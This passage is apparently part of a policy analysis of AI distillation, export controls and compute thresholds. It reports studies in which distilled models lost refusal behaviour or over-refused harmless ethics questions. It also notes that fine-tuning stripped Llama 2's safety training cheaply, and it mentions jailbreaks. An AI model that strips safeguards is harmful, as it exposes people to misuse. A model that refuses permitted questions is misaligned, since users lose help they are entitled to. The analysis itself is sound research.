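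The harm each month does also depends on whether attackers or defenders benefit more from the model. The letter's signatories expect defenders to gain from broad access. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence takes years to manufacture and distribute. Neither side offers measurements. The signatories' argument is stronger for software, where a defender who finds a flaw first can often repair it within days.

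### Do distilled models lose their safeguards?

Just Security argues that distillation can produce models with strong abilities and weak limits on their use. According to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Anthropic similarly claims that models built through large-scale distillation are unlikely to keep the original model's guardrails. Neither gives data, but academic researchers have tested the idea on small models.

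*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) provides the clearest support. The researchers distilled tasks into student models that already refused harmful requests. The students got better at the tasks but also complied with more harmful requests, even though the training data contained nothing dangerous. The prompt template made this increase in compliance worse. All the experiments used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, and automated judges decided what counted as harmful.

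Training on refusals doesn't reliably make models safer. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), researchers trained student models to copy the responses of OpenAI's o1-mini so that they would resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Only 3.1% of jailbreaks worked on o1-mini, yet the students became less safe. The researchers suspect that distillation magnified o1-mini's small flaws.

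Other results are mixed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares distilled reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. The distilled models were better at protecting private information, leaking it in 50% of cases when the prompt included three examples of leaking, compared with 97% for the ordinary models. But they refused 32% of harmless questions about ethics, compared with 0.5% for the ordinary models, and they rarely declined questions about events after their training ended, which they could not have known about.

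A developer that looks for the problem can fix at least some of it. *DART* (2026) trained a student to judge when different treatment of demographic groups is justified. The student picked up the teacher's reasoning without the unstated limits that kept the teacher's answers safe. *DART* then audited and repaired the student, and the final model was more accurate than the starting model (69% against 39%) and less toxic.

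A student model doesn't automatically inherit its teacher's safeguards, so its developer has to add them. Moonshot, for example, ran safety training on Kimi K2. A distilled model's safety depends more on the safeguards its developer adds than on where its training data came from.

Whether a distilled model keeps its teacher's safeguards matters less if its weights are released, because users can remove the safeguards anyway. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid most of the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 chat model with 70 billion weights, using a single chip and less than $200. Distillation tends to leave out dangerous answers that the teacher refused to give, whereas fine-tuning a released model can bring out any dangerous information it already contains. Lost safeguards are a bigger concern for people who use a distilled model through a website or an API, since they depend on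 its developer's safeguards.

### Does distillation undercut chip controls?

Amodei argues that distillation lets Chinese companies build much better models than their chips would normally allow, and so partly evade export controls. He thinks it can bring them within a few months of the United States, but not past it.

Suppose that distillation makes each unit of computing go $d$ times as far, so a company with compute $C$ can build what would otherwise take $d \times C$. If export controls halve $C$, they also halve $d \times C$, so the company loses the same proportion of its effective compute with or without distillation. CNAS, which wants both kinds of restriction, also says that chip controls limit how much distilled text Chinese developers can absorb.

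Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November but missed the date. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites a person familiar with the matter who blamed part of the delay on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. In October, Anthropic had stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, a technique distillers could use to draw out Claude's reasoning, as Zhou describes.

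A chip rule that took effect on 19 November may do more damage. It requires licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced American computing power to Chinese companies. People familiar with Moonshot's plans said that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all such access. The rule could also delay GLM-5.5 until 2027.

In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that measures against distillation have a nearer-term effect because they disrupt post-training for intermediate releases, while limits on computing power disrupt the pretraining behind flagship models. This agrees with the experiments on student models, in which the starting model set the limit. The reports rest on anonymous sources, though, and a company that releases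 a model late has a reason to blame US restrictions. Moonshot denies that K3's gains came from distillation.

As a side effect, chip controls can delay the open models that Western developers use. Moonshot and Z.ai make some of the strongest models these developers can download, so if the two companies take twice as long between releases, the developers also wait twice as long for their new models.

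### Must Western developers learn from Chinese models?

Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?* argues that American companies are not allowed to train competing models on answers from GPT or Claude, but can train them on answers from Chinese open-weight models. If some Chinese models were trained on American models' answers without permission, the only models whose answers American start-ups can lawfully use for training include some that got part of their skills from American models.

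The strongest models whose outputs developers can lawfully train on have mostly been Chinese, but there are others. The K2-Horizon team used OpenAI's gpt-oss to write hundreds of millions of training examples, and Olmo 3, Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron are also available. Training on Chinese models is becoming more restricted, because Moonshot has given K3 a stricter licence and Beijing has drafted export rules.

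The simplest remedy is for American companies to release stronger models. The signatories of the July letter want the government to give start-ups and researchers computing power and to pay for shared data sets and testing tools. Sequoia names Reflection, Thinking Machines and Nvidia as promising American developers, but argues that better pretraining won't be enough without a better teacher model.

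Sequoia therefore proposes that leading companies sell teaching rights, which would let a verified buyer train its own model on the seller's outputs for defined capabilities. The seller would count and audit the tokens, could offer a model some months behind its best, and could leave out sensitive biological and hacking skills. If companies won't sell these rights voluntarily, Sequoia suggests that the government could eventually make selling them a condition of major AI contracts.

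The delay is hard to set. If the teacher were four months old, buyers could often download a free open model with similar benchmark scores. The right would be worth paying for only if the teacher were newer, or better at work that public benchmarks don't measure. Private tests suggest that the older teacher might still be better at such work.

Sequoia would also let buyers publish the models they trained. Anyone, including Moonshot, could then lawfully train on the outputs of those models, so the seller would in effect be setting a price for releasing some of its model's skills to the whole world. A ban on publication would protect the seller better but do little for open models. Sequoia invests in companies that would like to buy these rights. The leading developers, who would have to sell them, have shown no sign of wanting to.

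### Can companies that trained on other people's text object?

One part of the charge of double standards is that American companies distil too. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) gives three examples: Stanford's Alpaca, Berkeley's Vicuna and Cursor's Composer 2. The first two were academic projects, which Toner says the industry largely accepts as long as the researchers aren't building a commercial competitor. Composer 2 is a poor example, because Cursor built it on published weights under an authorised partnership. Thinking Machines did train on K2.5's answers, but it didn't need false accounts to get them.

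The other part of the charge is harder to answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google trained their models on enormous amounts of text without asking the people who wrote it. The Fudan scholars point to a lawsuit in which authors accused Anthropic of downloading about 7 million pirated books. In June 2025 a court in California ruled that training on lawfully acquired books might be fair use, but let the claims over pirated copies go ahead. Three months later Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

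Just Security gives three replies. First, the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around restrictions. Second, authors can sue American companies in American courts, but Chinese developers are largely out of reach. Third, the government's interest in keeping advanced AI from China's military doesn't depend on whether American companies behaved well.

The first reply is a good one, and the court made a similar distinction between learning from a text and how a company obtained it. But by the same reasoning, a customer who pays for Claude's answers under its own name and trains on them has done nothing worse than break a contract. The authors' settlement supports the second reply, though it came only after Anthropic had used the books. The third reply applies only to countries that the US government regards as adversaries, so it can't justify stopping a French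 or American start-up.

The charge of hypocrisy therefore does little to excuse the false accounts. It is a stronger objection to the terms of service, in which companies that trained their models on other people's writing forbid customers to train models on the outputs.

### Why rules based on training compute miss distillation

Regulators often use training compute to decide which models need attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to test it, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Below that threshold, open-source models can be exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a lower threshold of $10^{23}$ operations for deciding whether a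 model is general-purpose, and acknowledge that compute is "an imperfect proxy" for capability.

Distillation makes training compute a weaker proxy because the student benefits from computation that someone else did. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe how a developer could use distillation to build a model while staying below a compute threshold that training it from scratch would have crossed. They recommend that regulators assume distillation reduces training compute by up to about tenfold, though they say the experiments behind such estimates weren't designed to measure that reduction.

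Epoch AI puts Kimi K2.5's training at $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is below the European threshold, but the adjustment would multiply that by ten and put it well above. A regulator would first have to establish that Moonshot had used distillation, which outsiders can't do. Applying the factor to every developer instead would be the same as lowering the threshold to $10^{24}$.

The Commission chose to count the compute spent on synthetic data. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers must include synthetic data generation along with pretraining and fine-tuning. This makes little difference to distillation through an API. Take the top of Lambert's estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax, 400 billion tokens, and assume a teacher that uses as many weights for each token as Kimi K3, 104 billion. At two operations per weight, writing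 the text took

$$2 \times 104\text{bn} \times 400\text{bn} \approx 8 \times 10^{22}$$

operations, less than 1% of the $10^{25}$ threshold. The rule has more effect on a developer that writes its pretraining data with a model of this size. Ten trillion tokens would add $2 \times 10^{24}$, about a fifth of the threshold.

Most of the value in text bought from a model comes from the compute used to train that model. In its summary *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper says that the compute used to train the original model also counts for distilled versions. That works when Google distils a small Gemini from a large one. A company that buys answers from a rival usually doesn't know how much compute went into the rival's model, and the summary doesn't say whether the company would have to count that compute.

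Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) agree in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, that synthetic data and other new methods have weakened the link between compute and capability. They still prefer compute to the alternatives because developers can estimate it before training and outsiders can check it. They recommend using it only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and updating the threshold regularly.

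The European Commission can individually designate strong models that fall below the EU's compute threshold. China's draft export rules go further by adding tests of size and performance. ChinaTalk estimates that the most compute-intensive Chinese models used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, a fifth of the draft's compute threshold. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would also have fallen below it.

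### What each measure would close

Testing would measure a model's capabilities directly, wherever they came from, but an open-weight model has to be tested before release because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. The British and American institutes showed that this is possible by publishing preliminary results on K3 a few days before Moonshot published the weights, but they had no power to delay the release. An American testing law couldn't stop a Chinese developer from publishing either, and Amodei accepts that testing would need China's cooperation to be effective. Testers would also have to assume that users will remove an open model's safeguards.

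To work, restrictions on distillation have to cover a large grey market. CNAS describes Chinese resellers that pass requests through changing servers and accounts, and one reseller lists the cost of banned accounts as an ordinary business expense. A distiller can also use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, and Amazon promises customers that it won't share their prompts or the model's answers with the model's developer. Adding a company to the Entity List may not stop it from buying a model's answers, because the Commerce Department doesn't treat API access as an item it controls.

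None of the measures does much about espionage. Toner lists a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messages, a former Google employee convicted in January 2026 of stealing secrets about its AI chips, and the theft in April of four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to the leading companies. The measures also would not stop researchers from reading papers or changing jobs.

In the table, "do nothing" means keeping the rules that were in force in early December 2026.

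| Measure | Downloading weights | Training on a closed model's outputs | Training a strong model independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict open release | Closes it for new models from countries that enforce the rule; old and foreign models remain | Leaves it open, but small developers lose new base models to train | Slows developers who learn from published designs |
| Restrict distillation | Leaves it open | Slows it and raises the cost; resellers remain | Almost no effect |
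| Restrict chips | Leaves it open, but makes the largest models harder to run | Limits how much a student can gain | Slows it most, especially pretraining |
| Test all capable models | Can stop a dangerous release if the developer's government enforces the result | Leaves it open | Leaves it open, but reveals what the model can do |
| Do nothing | Open | Open, apart from companies' own defences | Open, within existing chip controls |
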